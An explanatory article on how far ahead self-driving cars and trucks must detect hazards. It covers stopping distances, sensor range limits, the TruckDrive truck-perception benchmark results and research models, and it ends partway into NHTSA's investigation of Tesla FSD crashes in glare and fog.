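# Long-range hazard detection in self-driving vehicles: sensor range, occlusion and slow-developing dangers

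## How far ahead a self-driving vehicle must see

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of a driver's work. To avoid a hazard, it must detect and interpret it, then act while there is still room to stop or steer away. Stopping distance increases quickly with speed. A car can stop in about 15 metres at 25 mph but needs around 100 metres at motorway speed, where a loaded truck needs 150 or more. Long-range hazard detection means finding hazards at these longer distances, even when rain or glare reduces visibility or hills and parked cars block the view, and sometimes before a hazard looks dangerous.

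People use "self-driving" for two different products. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody has to watch the road. Those conditions, which include the roads, speeds and weather in which the system has approval to drive, are its operational design domain. Driver assistance also steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, under which the US road safety regulator NHTSA collects crash reports, makes the same distinction. On the six-level scale of the engineering body SAE, Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving and Level 2 as driver assistance. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces the SAE chart, states that at Level 2 the human is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A person is therefore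 supposed to catch any hazard that driver assistance misses, but there may be nobody in the driver's seat when an automated driving system misses one.

### From sensor to brake pedal

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, equips its vehicles with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels, so the vehicle uses it to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. But it depends on light from the surroundings, and a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so software has to estimate it. Lidar emits its own laser beams and measures distance by timing or comparing the reflections. Waymo (2026) explains in an account of its latest sensors that this produces a three-dimensional cloud of points by day or night. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and velocity and, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+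 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

Waymo has a commercial stake in the three-sensor approach, and water droplets interfere with lidar in heavy rain, according to Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work done at the US standards institute NIST. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025), a paper on warning human drivers about unsafe overtaking, gives detection ranges of up to 200 metres for in-car radar and lidar and 250 metres for cameras. A sensor can detect an object at those distances, but whether the software can identify it becomes much less certain as the distance grows.

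Three pieces of software work in sequence between the sensors and the brakes. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, surfaces and free space, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead, a kerb to the right and clear road in between. Prediction estimates where the other road users on that list will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed, which the steering, motor and brakes carry out. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, prediction does not estimate where that pedestrian will go, and the planner treats the space as free.

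These stages are somewhat less distinct in real systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts train together and pass each other long strings of learned numbers as well as a list of objects. The order is still recognisable, from fused sensor data to objects, then the likely behaviour of others, and finally a trajectory. A separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in the 2025 description the driving model supplies some of the signals for the check, so the layer may offer little protection against an object the model has missed entirely.

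### The stopping-distance formula

Stopping distance is the distance a vehicle covers between the moment a hazard is detectable and standstill. Call the vehicle's speed v, in metres per second. For a reaction time of t seconds the system is still sensing and computing, and the vehicle rolls on at full speed, covering vt metres. Then the brakes slow it at a steady rate a, in metres per second per second. Getting from v down to zero takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking uses up v²/2a metres. The whole distance d, in metres, is

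d = vt + v²/2a

The inputs in these four examples are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any particular vehicle.

| Vehicle and road | Speed | t | a | Reaction distance, vt | Braking distance, v²/2a | Stopping distance, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry city street | 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | about 15 m |
| Car, dry motorway | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 16.7 m | 79.4 m | about 96 m |
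| Car, wet motorway | 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 16.7 m | 138.9 m | about 156 m |
| Loaded truck, dry motorway | 105 km/h (29.2 m/s) | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 29.2 m | 121.5 m | about 151 m |

These distances roughly match published figures. Oxfordshire County Council's *Don't drive too close* tells British drivers to allow 96 metres at 70 mph (113 km/h) in the dry. For trucks, *Long Stopping Distances* (2016), advice from the US truck regulator, gives almost two football fields at highway speed. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 to 200 metres or more for a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h.

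The value of a depends mostly on grip. On a level road, the maximum deceleration is the friction coefficient between tyre and road multiplied by gravity, 9.8 m/s². Vassilev and colleagues use coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, so the 4 m/s² in the table represents a fairly ordinary wet road and is far from the worst case. In their example, a drop in friction from 0.75 to 0.25 increases the stopping distance at 30 mph from 25.84 to 50.72 metres, with a one-second reaction time in both cases.

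The reaction time, t, is harder to pin down. *COLA* (2023), a study of computing delays in driverless cars, divides it into the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time for perception, prediction and planning, and any time a frame spends queueing while the computer finishes an earlier one. The study puts typical machine reactions below 0.15 seconds, against 0.7 to 1.5 for humans, but it measures only up to the driving decision, before the brakes take effect. It also finds that occasional slow cycles matter more for safety than the average cycle. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports 0.277 seconds for a student team's driverless race car. Vassilev and colleagues cite older data from Google and Mercedes-Benz test vehicles in California, which averaged 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. Half a second is therefore a middling guess, and it matches the value that *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous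 Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) found in the literature. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 5 metres before any braking if t is 0.15 seconds, and 31 metres if it is 0.93.

With driver assistance, the formula may have to use the human driver's reaction time instead. US road design assumes 2.5 seconds, according to the 2021 survey. Britain's official figures assume 0.67 seconds for an alert driver. Brake, a road safety charity, considers that a minimum, because the research body TRL told it that the average is 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 129 metres to stop the car on the dry motorway, instead of 96.

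### Turning the formula round

Often the known quantity is the view ahead, and the question is how fast a vehicle may safely go. Sight distance, s, is the length of road ahead over which the vehicle can in practice detect a given hazard. It differs from hazard to hazard: a truck shows up much further off than a tyre lying in the lane. Setting the stopping distance equal to s gives v² + 2atv − 2as = 0, and the positive solution is

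v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

With the table's values and 80 metres of sight distance, the car can stop in time from about 109 km/h on a dry road and 84 km/h on a wet one. The loaded truck can stop in time from 74 km/h. *The Official Highway Code* gives drivers the same rule in words, telling them to choose a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

Doubling the speed more than doubles the stopping distance, because the reaction part, vt, doubles while the braking part, which contains v², quadruples. For the car on a dry road, going from 60 to 120 km/h increases the total from 28 metres to 96.

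This is why developers could make considerable progress in cities with short-range perception. At 25 mph, a car takes more than 7 seconds to travel 80 metres, which is within the 5 to 10 second horizon of modern prediction and planning software, according to Ghilotti and colleagues. At 120 km/h, it takes 2.4 seconds. The slower car also has more room for other errors, since it can stop within 38 metres even on a wet road with a slow two-second reaction. Similarly, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found in simulations that equally probable perception failures reduced safety more in fast, free driving than at intersections, and therefore recommends that developers improve motorway perception first.

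A vehicle must see at least far enough ahead to make an emergency stop, but one that relied on emergency stops for every obstacle would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to follow. According to *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, driving above 100 km/h requires a perception range of at least 250 metres, compared with 50 to 100 metres in city driving, to leave a margin for planning and braking. The formula also assumes that the hazard is stationary. If two vehicles approach each other at 100 km/h each, a 250-metre gap closes in 4.5 seconds. Safe overtaking on a country road can require a view of up to 900 metres, according to *You Shall Not Pass*, far beyond the range of the in-car sensors that paper lists.

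### Ways a response comes too late

A vehicle can respond too late because the hazard was out of range, weather or light blurred it, something nearer hid it, the system misread it, or the system understood it but responded too weakly. Each case below tests one or more of these causes, and real crashes tend to combine them.

If the loaded truck is travelling at 120 km/h with only 80 metres of sight distance, it has 47 metres left for braking after a one-second reaction, and it reaches the obstacle still doing about 101 km/h. Ghilotti and colleagues write that sensing and planning delays use up the entire 2.4 seconds the truck would take to cover 80 metres at that speed. That seems too strong, given the reaction times above. Even with a fast computer, the truck could not stop within 80 metres, because braking alone takes 159 metres.

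Vassilev and colleagues tested how poor visibility affects stop-sign detection. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and recorded how confident five off-the-shelf camera models were that the sign was there. To pass, the models' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stay at or above that level. The models passed easily in clear weather with an unobstructed sign. Among the weather conditions, fog and low light impaired detection most. In one run with night-time rain and a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and passed the threshold only at about 12.5 metres. A planner using such output might start braking and then release the brakes.

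Even in clear weather, the models recognised the sign late when the ambulance hid part of it. Average confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and passed the threshold only within 13.55 metres. By the inverse formula, with the same one-second reaction and dry grip, the car could have stopped within that distance only if it was travelling at about 19 mph or less. These were general-purpose models using only camera images, without lidar or a map, so the distances don't show how any commercial vehicle performs. However, every system faces a trade-off in setting the threshold. A lower one would have brought earlier recognition but also more false alarms, causing the car to brake or steer for a hazard that is not there.

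Occlusion occurs when something nearer hides an object or a stretch of road, and the road itself can cause it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) models a car whose sensor range shrinks from 50 metres to as little as 15 as it nears the crest of a hill. With the table's dry-road values, a car can stop within 15 metres from about 41 km/h, but the simulated car can travel at 54. A planner that checks only for visible obstacles would not slow the car for the hidden road. The paper's planner tracks where unseen road users could be and slows the car in advance, so that it does not need to make an emergency stop.

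The risk of misreading a scene is harder to express as a distance. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with clear lanes beside it. The perception system could detect the objects and free space correctly, and driving on would still be a bad idea. Waymo uses a model trained on language and images to catch such hazards, but concedes that models of this type are too slow to control the car in real time.

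Even a vehicle that detects a hazard in time can brake too gently. At 25 mph, braking at 3 m/s² instead of 7 lengthens the stop from 15 metres to 26. If the obstacle was at the original stopping point, the car hits it at about 19 mph. *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), a study by the American insurers' institute IIHS, examined more than 5,000 crashes by human drivers. It found that sensing and perceiving errors were the sole cause of only 23 percent, while planning and deciding errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, contributed to about 40 percent. Self-driving vehicles may make these errors in different proportions, but longer-range sensors would do little to help a vehicle whose planner drives too fast.

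Some hazards are not yet visible when the vehicle approaches. A hillside that will give way in ten minutes looks much like a stable one, and a road can look sound after the ground beneath it has washed out. The sight distance for such a hazard is zero or close to it, whatever the lidar's range, so a timely warning has to come from outside the vehicle, such as from a road operator, a weather service, or someone who reached the hazard earlier.

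## What sensors and models detect beyond 150 metres: the TruckDrive tests

How far away a self-driving vehicle can detect a hazard in plain view depends first on how much signal its sensors receive from it. The sensors receive very little of the light, laser beams and radio waves that a car 500 metres ahead reflects, and the software has to identify the car from that. Developers of self-driving trucks quote sensor ranges of 400 metres and more, but in tests on TruckDrive, a public set of recordings from a truck with such sensors, most perception models lost much of their accuracy well before 400 metres.

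### Pixels, laser points and radar echoes

An object's size in a camera image depends on its distance and the lens. If f is the focal length in pixels, H the object's height and Z its distance, both in metres, the object's height in the image is

h = fH / Z

The same formula gives the width. Ghilotti and colleagues fitted their test truck with cameras that record 3,848 by 2,168 pixels, using three kinds of lens. The narrowest lens has a focal length of about 7,350 pixels and covers roughly 29 degrees horizontally. The widest has a focal length of about 1,330 pixels and covers roughly 111 degrees. The table shows the result for a car 1.9 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, viewed from behind, and for a pedestrian 0.7 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall.

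| Distance | Car, narrow lens | Pedestrian, narrow lens | Car, wide lens | Pedestrian, wide lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 279 × 250 px | 103 × 250 px | 51 × 45 px | 19 × 45 px |
| 200 m | 70 × 62 px | 26 × 62 px | 13 × 11 px | 5 × 11 px |
| 500 m | 28 × 25 px | 10 × 25 px | 5 × 5 px | 2 × 5 px |

An object ten times farther away fills a hundredth as many pixels. The narrow lens still gives a usable picture of a car at 500 metres, but at 200 metres it covers a strip only 105 metres wide, so a truck needs wide lenses as well.

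Lidar coverage thins out for a similar reason, because the beams leave at fixed angles and the gaps between them widen with distance. The long-range lidars on the same truck spread about 100 lines over a vertical angle of 30 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 26 centimetres apart at 50 metres and just over a metre apart at 200. Six or seven lines hit a pedestrian at 50 metres, one or two at 200, and sometimes none at 400. The horizontal gaps widen too, so an object four times as far away gets roughly a sixteenth as many points, although overlapping lidars add some back. In *Telescope*, Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) point out that the strength of a diffuse reflection also falls with the square of distance, and conclude that only cameras can give dense coverage at hundreds of metres.

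Radar measures distance and speed well at long range but direction poorly. A beam from an antenna of width D spreads over an angle of roughly λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength. Vehicle radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, according to *Taking self-driving trucks to new dimensions with 4D radar*, an article by Hinricher, a hardware engineer at the truck developer Kodiak. With an antenna 20 centimetres wide, for example, the beam is about one metre across at 50 metres and four metres across at 200, wider than a typical American motorway lane. Two cars side by side at that distance can merge into one echo if they are travelling at the same speed. A distant object also returns only a few echoes (Bang, Baek and colleagues, *Horizon3D*, 2026).

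Hinricher explains that conventional vehicle radar also has difficulty distinguishing a bridge or an overhead sign from a stopped vehicle, because it does not measure height. Automatic emergency braking in cars avoids this by using a radar with a vertical field of view so small that overhead signs do not appear in it for the first 50 metres, and by braking only for objects detected within that distance. This works for a car, but a loaded truck at motorway speed needs at least three times that distance.

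### Pulsed and frequency-modulated lidar

A conventional lidar emits short pulses of light and calculates distance from the time each reflection takes to return, which is about 1.3 millionths of a second for an object 200 metres away. Sunlight and other lidars can interfere with the faint returning pulse. *FirstLight Lidar* (2023), a post by Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, states that this interference limits pulsed lidar to a couple of hundred metres.

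A frequency-modulated lidar emits a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls steadily. By the time a reflection returns, the outgoing light has a different frequency. The sensor mixes the two and measures the difference, which grows with the delay and therefore with the distance. An object approaching at speed v also raises the reflection's frequency by 2v/λ, so at a wavelength of 1,500 nanometres, a closing speed of 30 metres per second produces a shift of 40 megahertz. This shift changes the measured difference in opposite directions when the beam's frequency is rising and when it is falling, so the sensor can compare the two measurements to separate speed from distance.

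Every laser point therefore comes with a speed, whereas a pulsed lidar has to compare successive scans to work out how fast something is moving. At long range, this helps the software pick out a stopped car among moving ones from only a few points. But the sensor measures only movement towards or away from it, so a pedestrian walking straight across the road shows almost no speed. Because of this, Ghilotti and colleagues left out scenes with mostly sideways motion when they used lidar speeds to label moving objects.

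Mixing also filters out light that does not match the sensor's own beam. Aurora says this design has a range of over 400 metres and is free from interference. Its trucks depend on this kind of lidar, so the company has an interest in a favourable comparison. The seven long-range lidars in TruckDrive, made by Aeva, work on the same principle and measure up to 400 metres.

### What truck developers claim

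Aurora says in *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) that its lidar has a range of more than 450 metres and promises 1,000 for the next generation. It also claims a range of up to a kilometre for the long-range sensors on the trucks it presented in July 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*. In slides for the California Transportation Commission in May 2026, Aurora (2026) described this range as "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon".

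The 34 seconds is the time a truck takes to cover 1,000 metres at about 65 mph. The software could use all of that time only if it recognised an object as soon as the first laser light came back. Lidar lines would need to be about 0.05 degrees apart for even two of them to hit a pedestrian at 1,000 metres, which is one-sixth of the spacing in the TruckDrive estimate above.

Aurora's *Detecting a pedestrian at night* gives a more useful figure, describing a truck that recognised a person on the hard shoulder from more than 300 metres away in the dark and changed lanes to leave room. That distance is two-thirds of the lidar's rated range, but at 65 mph it still gives the truck about ten seconds before reaching the person. This is a single video that Aurora chose, so it doesn't show how often the trucks recognise pedestrians that far away.

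Lidar range is shorter still for dark objects. Suppose a lidar's maximum range is 450 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of its light. A surface that reflects 10% returns an eighth as much light, and since the signal falls with the square of distance, the lidar can detect it only out to about 160 metres. Aurora's January account emphasises dark hazards but does not state how reflective an object has to be for the 450-metre figure to apply.

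The software must also decide whether small or unfamiliar objects matter. Aurora describes a second layer of software, the Remainder Explainer, which examines sensor returns that the main perception system has not matched to a known type of object. It scores each one by size, likely material and motion, so that the truck avoids a cinder block but can drive over a plastic bag. Aurora reports that near El Paso this layer detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, and the truck drove around it, although the software had never encountered one in training. Aurora does not say how far away the trailer was when the software detected it.

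Kodiak's claims concern a newer radar from the supplier ZF. Hinricher writes that it uses four linked chips with 192 channels to measure height as well as direction, and that it lets Kodiak's software track the speed of vehicles up to 350 metres away. His examples include vehicles under an overpass at 270 metres and vehicles in rain at 290 metres. At 270 metres, a bridge four metres above a car's roof is less than one degree higher than the roof from the radar's position, so telling them apart would be a considerable advance on conventional radar. Like Aurora, Hinricher gives no rate of missed objects or false alarms.

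### The TruckDrive recordings

TruckDrive provides error rates, though for different software. Torc Robotics, another developer of self-driving trucks, and Princeton University published it in 2026. Over two years, their truck recorded 3,828 sequences of 15 to 25 seconds in eight US states, mostly on highways and at speeds up to 130 km/h. The truck carried the seven long-range lidars, three short-range ones, ten radars and 11 to 15 cameras.

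The recordings contain 475,000 frames, each a synchronised snapshot from all the sensors, and 165,000 of them are labelled. Ghilotti and colleagues provide 3D labels, which give an object's position and size, out to 400 metres. Their 2D labels, which are boxes on the camera image, extend to 1,000 metres. Most earlier datasets mainly cover city traffic, so their labels stop at around 70 to 100 metres. A few extend further, such as Argoverse 2 at 250 metres and MAN TruckScenes, another truck dataset, at 226 metres. A model could therefore do very well on the standard tests without having to detect an object at a truck's braking distance.

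Human annotators drew the first boxes. Software then compared them with the output of a 2D detector, filled in missing frames, smoothed the objects' paths and turned some unmatched detections into new 3D boxes. Some of the distant labels are therefore estimates. The conditions are also fairly favourable, with about 86% of the sequences in daylight and roughly 10% each in fog and precipitation.

### Detection scores by distance

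The researchers trained existing models on about 140,000 labelled frames and tested them on 25,000 others. The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that falls when a model misses objects or draws boxes where there are none. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough.

| Model | Sensors and task | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
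|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | Camera, 3D | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.33% | – |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar, 3D | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% | – |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera, 3D | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% | – |
| DINO | Camera, 2D | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| ViTDet | Camera, 2D | 58.3% | 51.8% | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| YOLO11x | Camera, 2D | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |

Far3D, which uses only cameras, does best of the 3D models within 50 metres but detects practically nothing beyond 150, partly because of how the researchers adapted it. Far3D sorts its distance estimates into 50 steps. To save memory, the researchers extended the range from 100 metres to 250 without adding steps, so each now covers about 5 metres on average instead of 2. The training labels also stopped at 250 metres although the images show objects up to a kilometre away, which gave the model a confusing signal. Its 0.33% is therefore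 a poor guide to what a camera system designed for this distance could achieve.

For the two lidar models, BEVFusion and TransFusion-L, nearly all of the drop in score comes before 150 metres, and the scores then barely change up to 250. The paper's abstract, however, states that current models "do not generalize to ranges beyond 150 meters", with drops of 31 to 99%. Adding cameras to lidar raises the score by less than half a percentage point at 150 to 250 metres. BEVFusion shrinks its camera images to 704 by 256 pixels, which removes most of the detail a camera could contribute at that distance.

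The 2D detectors score much higher, but they only have to find an object in the image, not place it in space. They also lose detail because they shrink the images. YOLO11x reduces them to 640 pixels wide, a sixth of the original width, so a car at 500 metres goes from 25 pixels tall to about 4. DINO allows widths up to 1,333 pixels, which leaves the car about 9 pixels tall.

Two features of the 2D test affect how to read the last column. First, the test groups objects by their height in the image, not by their measured distance. The researchers counted every object less than 56 pixels tall as "beyond 250 metres", because a 1.9-metre object is 56 pixels tall at that distance. By the formula above, an average piece of road debris or traffic cone, about a metre tall, enters this group at 137 metres, and a truck trailer at about 490 metres. The 15.3% is therefore a score for objects that look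 small in the image, some of them well within the distance at which a truck would have to brake.

Second, the score depends heavily on precise box placement, because it is averaged over ten overlap requirements, from 50 to 95%. If a detector places its box five pixels to one side of a car at 50 metres, the overlap is still 96%. At 500 metres, the same error reduces the overlap to 70%, and the box fails about half of the requirements. A low score can mean that the model found a distant car but drew the box slightly off, which is a much smaller failure than missing the car when a truck is deciding whether to slow down.

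### Depth, tracking and planning

To brake at the right moment, the vehicle also needs to know how far away the object is. TruckDrive includes a pair of forward cameras 1.57 metres apart, and stereo models calculate distance from the shift in an object's position between the two images. The shift in pixels is fb/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the spacing between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. It is about 58 pixels at 200 metres and 23 at 500.

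The models shrink the images to a third of their width, which reduces these shifts to about 19 and 8 pixels. A one-pixel mistake then causes a distance error of roughly 10 metres at 200 metres and 65 metres at 500, because the error grows with the square of distance. The measured results follow this pattern. BridgeDepth, the best stereo model at short range, was off by an average of 2.5 metres within 50 metres, 20 metres at 150 to 250, and 69 metres beyond 250. UniDepthV2, which estimates distance from a single image, did about as well within 50 metres but was off by 28 metres at 150 to 250 and 103 metres beyond 250.

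Tracking follows the same object from frame to frame to estimate the speed and direction needed for prediction. The best tracker, CenterPoint, scored 13% on a measure that combines missed objects, false objects and mix-ups between objects, and it matched only 21.5% of the labelled objects. The trackers use boxes from a detector, which was BEVFusion for CenterPoint, so they also miss the objects the detector misses. In a separate test, the model 4DMOS marked which lidar points belonged to moving objects. Its overlap with the correct answer fell from 32% within 50 metres to under 6% at 150 to 250 metres, even after training on TruckDrive.

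The planning test is less informative because it covers only 1.2 seconds of driving. The researchers tested UniAD, a single network that goes from sensor data to a planned path, by comparing its path with the one the human driver took. The average gap grew from 0.57 metres after 0.2 seconds to 3.42 metres after 1.2 seconds. At 120 km/h a truck travels 40 metres in 1.2 seconds but takes 7.5 seconds to reach an object 250 metres away, so a planner that ignored everything in the distance could do quite well on such a test. Ghilotti and colleagues report that UniAD's path error stayed low even though it mostly learned to drive straight on and tracked almost nothing.

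### Why a top-down grid becomes too large

UniAD, BEVFusion and many similar models arrange sensor data in a top-down grid. Each cell covers a square of ground and holds learned numbers that represent what is there. The grid makes it easy to combine camera and lidar data, and it works well in cities.

A grid that extends R metres in every direction, with cells c metres wide, has (2R/c)² cells. With half-metre cells, a range of 50 metres requires 40,000 cells, 250 metres requires a million, and 400 metres requires 2.56 million. The model stores and processes every cell, though most contain nothing useful. Engineers can avoid this growth in cell count only by making the cells larger.

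Ghilotti and colleagues extended UniAD's range but kept its grid at 200 by 200 cells. They describe the area as 250 by 250 metres, which would make each cell 1.25 metres wide, but their technical supplement gives the limit as 250 metres in each direction. That makes the grid 500 metres across and each cell 2.5 metres wide, compared with half a metre at the original range of about 50 metres. A car is narrower than one of these larger cells, and a piece of debris 40 centimetres across covers less than 3% of one.

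Half-metre cells would have taken 25 times the memory. The researchers had at most eight graphics processors of a 2017 design, with 32 gigabytes each, and a truck developer could afford more. But doubling the range still quadruples the number of grid cells, and a truck's onboard computer has to process them many times per second.

### Research models and working trucks

These results do not measure what deployed fleets can do, because they come from research models that Torc and Princeton retrained on recordings from a single company's truck. Most of the models were developed for city driving or ordinary photographs. Aurora writes that its tracking network extracts the raw sensor data around each object and uses it to refine the object's position and speed. If so, its trucks may avoid much of the loss that comes from shrinking whole images or enlarging grid cells. But Aurora also says that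 a small error in a distant object's estimated position can change which side the truck passes it on.

The detection scores also treat each frame separately, while a moving truck gets many chances to detect the same object. At 120 km/h, the truck takes 3 seconds to get from 250 to 150 metres away from a stationary car, and the long-range lidars complete 30 scans in that time. One missed scan hardly matters, but a car that is too small or too dark to detect in one scan will often be missed in the next one too, so the 30 chances are far from independent.

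Companies don't publish error rates with their detection ranges, and the error rates researchers publish are for models that no company is known to use on the road. The TruckDrive tests are therefore better evidence about the causes of poor long-range detection, particularly shrunken images and coarse grids, than about how safe any existing truck is. The three proposals below try to remove those causes.

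### Storing only the occupied space

*Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (2025), by several of the same researchers, presents LRS4Fusion, a model that stores only the parts of space where a sensor has detected something. It works in five steps.

1. The model projects the lidar points onto each camera image and uses them as anchors to estimate a distance for every pixel.
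2. It uses those distances to place the image information in 3D space, divided into small blocks, and keeps only the blocks that contain something.
3. It does the same with the lidar points and merges the two lists. Where only one sensor has detected something, the other's entry is zero.
4. It takes the blocks from the previous frame and moves them to where they should be now, using the truck's own motion and the speeds that the lidar measured. Each occupied block then draws on nearby blocks from the earlier frame. The model adds no new blocks in this step, so the list does not grow over time.
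5. Before any training on labelled objects, the model practises predicting lidar scans. The recordings supply the answers, since each laser return marks an occupied point and the path leading to it must be empty.

The last step, training on unlabelled scans, matters because distant objects are rare in labelled data and labelling more of them is expensive. In tests at distances up to 250 metres, LRS4Fusion scored 52.6% mAP, against 41.6% for the next best model and 40.1% for BEVFusion. It still scored 49.6% without this training, so most of the gain came from the other changes. Using one second of past data worked better than using three, probably because at highway speed the scene moves too far in three seconds to line up well.

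The 52.6% does not belong in the table above because the researchers used an earlier Torc dataset for this test, and BEVFusion scored well above the 26.5% it reached on TruckDrive. They report a single score for the whole range, so it is unclear how much of the improvement lies beyond 150 metres. People made up less than 0.5% of the labelled objects in training, and there were only 157 labelled bicycles.

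In TruckDrive's own test of predicting lidar scans, LRS4Fusion outperformed the two rival models. Apart from rounding, the figures for all three models are identical to those in the 2025 paper. Either the two datasets share recordings or the researchers carried the numbers over, so the TruckDrive result adds little independent support.

### Magnifying distant objects

Telescope, the model that Ewen and colleagues built at Torc and Princeton, first uses a small network to estimate where distant objects are in a camera image. This network works from a copy shrunk to 256 or 512 pixels wide. The model then warps the full image to enlarge that area and shrink its surroundings. A detector searches the warped image, and the model converts the detector's bounding boxes back to the original coordinates.

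In the formula for the warp, each point x at distance r from the centre o of the magnified area moves to

Φ(x) = (1 − w)x + w[o + (x − o) tanh(αr)/r]

The weight w is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge of the magnified area, so the rest of the image is unchanged. For small r, tanh(αr)/r is close to α. The researchers set α to 2, so an object at the exact centre doubles in width and height and fills four times as many pixels. Further out, the magnification weakens and turns into compression before the edge.

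On TruckDrive, Telescope scored 32.6% beyond 250 metres, compared with 18.5% for the best earlier method tested. The warp accounts for only a small part of this gain. A version without it scored 29.2%, using the same large pretrained image network (SAM3, trained to outline objects in pictures) and a training method in which the detector learns to correct deliberately misplaced boxes. That training method alone raised the version's score from 17.1% to 29.2%. Adding the warp raised the score by about 3 points beyond 250 metres but lowered it by 8 points within 50 metres. Across all distances, the warp considerably improved detection of pedestrians and bicycles but lowered the score for debris, such as a shed tyre in a truck's lane, from 45.1% to 39.7%.

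These scores depend so much on the test that a difference of a few points between models from separate papers means very little. Ewen and colleagues also retrained DINO on TruckDrive, with different image sizes and more rounds of training, and estimated distances from the typical height of each type of object. DINO's score within 50 metres was 33.5%, down from 63.9% in the original TruckDrive test, while its score beyond 250 metres rose from 15.3% to 17.9%.

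### Combining radar and cameras without a full grid

Horizon3D, from Seoul National University, does not use lidar, which its developers consider too expensive for wide use. It looks for likely objects in the radar and camera data and places a limited number of adjustable ellipses at those locations. Each ellipse has a position, size, direction and speed. The model uses nearby radar and image data to refine each ellipse's shape over several rounds, then transfers the result to a top-down map, filling only the occupied cells. Distant objects provide few radar echoes and pixels, so the model adds information from up to eight earlier frames, after moving each object forward according to its estimated speed.

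Bang and colleagues tested it on MAN TruckScenes. It used 3.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.5 for a radar and camera version of BEVFusion, and ran twice as fast, at 8.5 frames per second. At that rate, a truck driving at 120 km/h travels about 4 metres between frames. Overall, the score rose from 18.2% to 23.6%.

Most of that improvement was at shorter distances. Horizon3D scored nearly 8 points higher than BEVFusion within 25 metres, but only 1.5 points higher between 100 and 150 metres (8.9% against 7.4%). The test covered distances only up to 150 metres, which is about how far a loaded truck travels before stopping on a dry motorway.

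## Driver assistance in glare, fog and darkness: Tesla, Xiaomi and Ford

Low sun, fog or dust can reduce a car's sight distance from hundreds of metres to a few dozen in seconds. With driver assistance, the driver has to respond, but may need a warning from the system if they have stopped paying close attention. The largest investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a driver assistance system despite its name and relies entirely on cameras.

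### The Tesla visibility investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after it identified four crash reports. In each, a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, and then crashed. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

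NHTSA first investigated whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and narrowed it to an alleged defect in FSD's "degradation detection system", the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars.

By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one on November 28, 2023. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these,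 FSD lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead in its path. NHTSA does not say how many there were or make clear whether they are among the nine.

Losing the vehicle ahead and failing to warn the driver are separate failures, and a crash usually happens only when both occur. If FSD loses a car in the glare but warns the driver several seconds earlier, the driver can brake. But detection and warning depend on the same camera images, so conditions that cause one failure can easily cause the other.

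NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second summary of the same title (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including 2025 and 2026 models that the first stage left out, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and NHTSA typically completes it within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

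### What Tesla has answered

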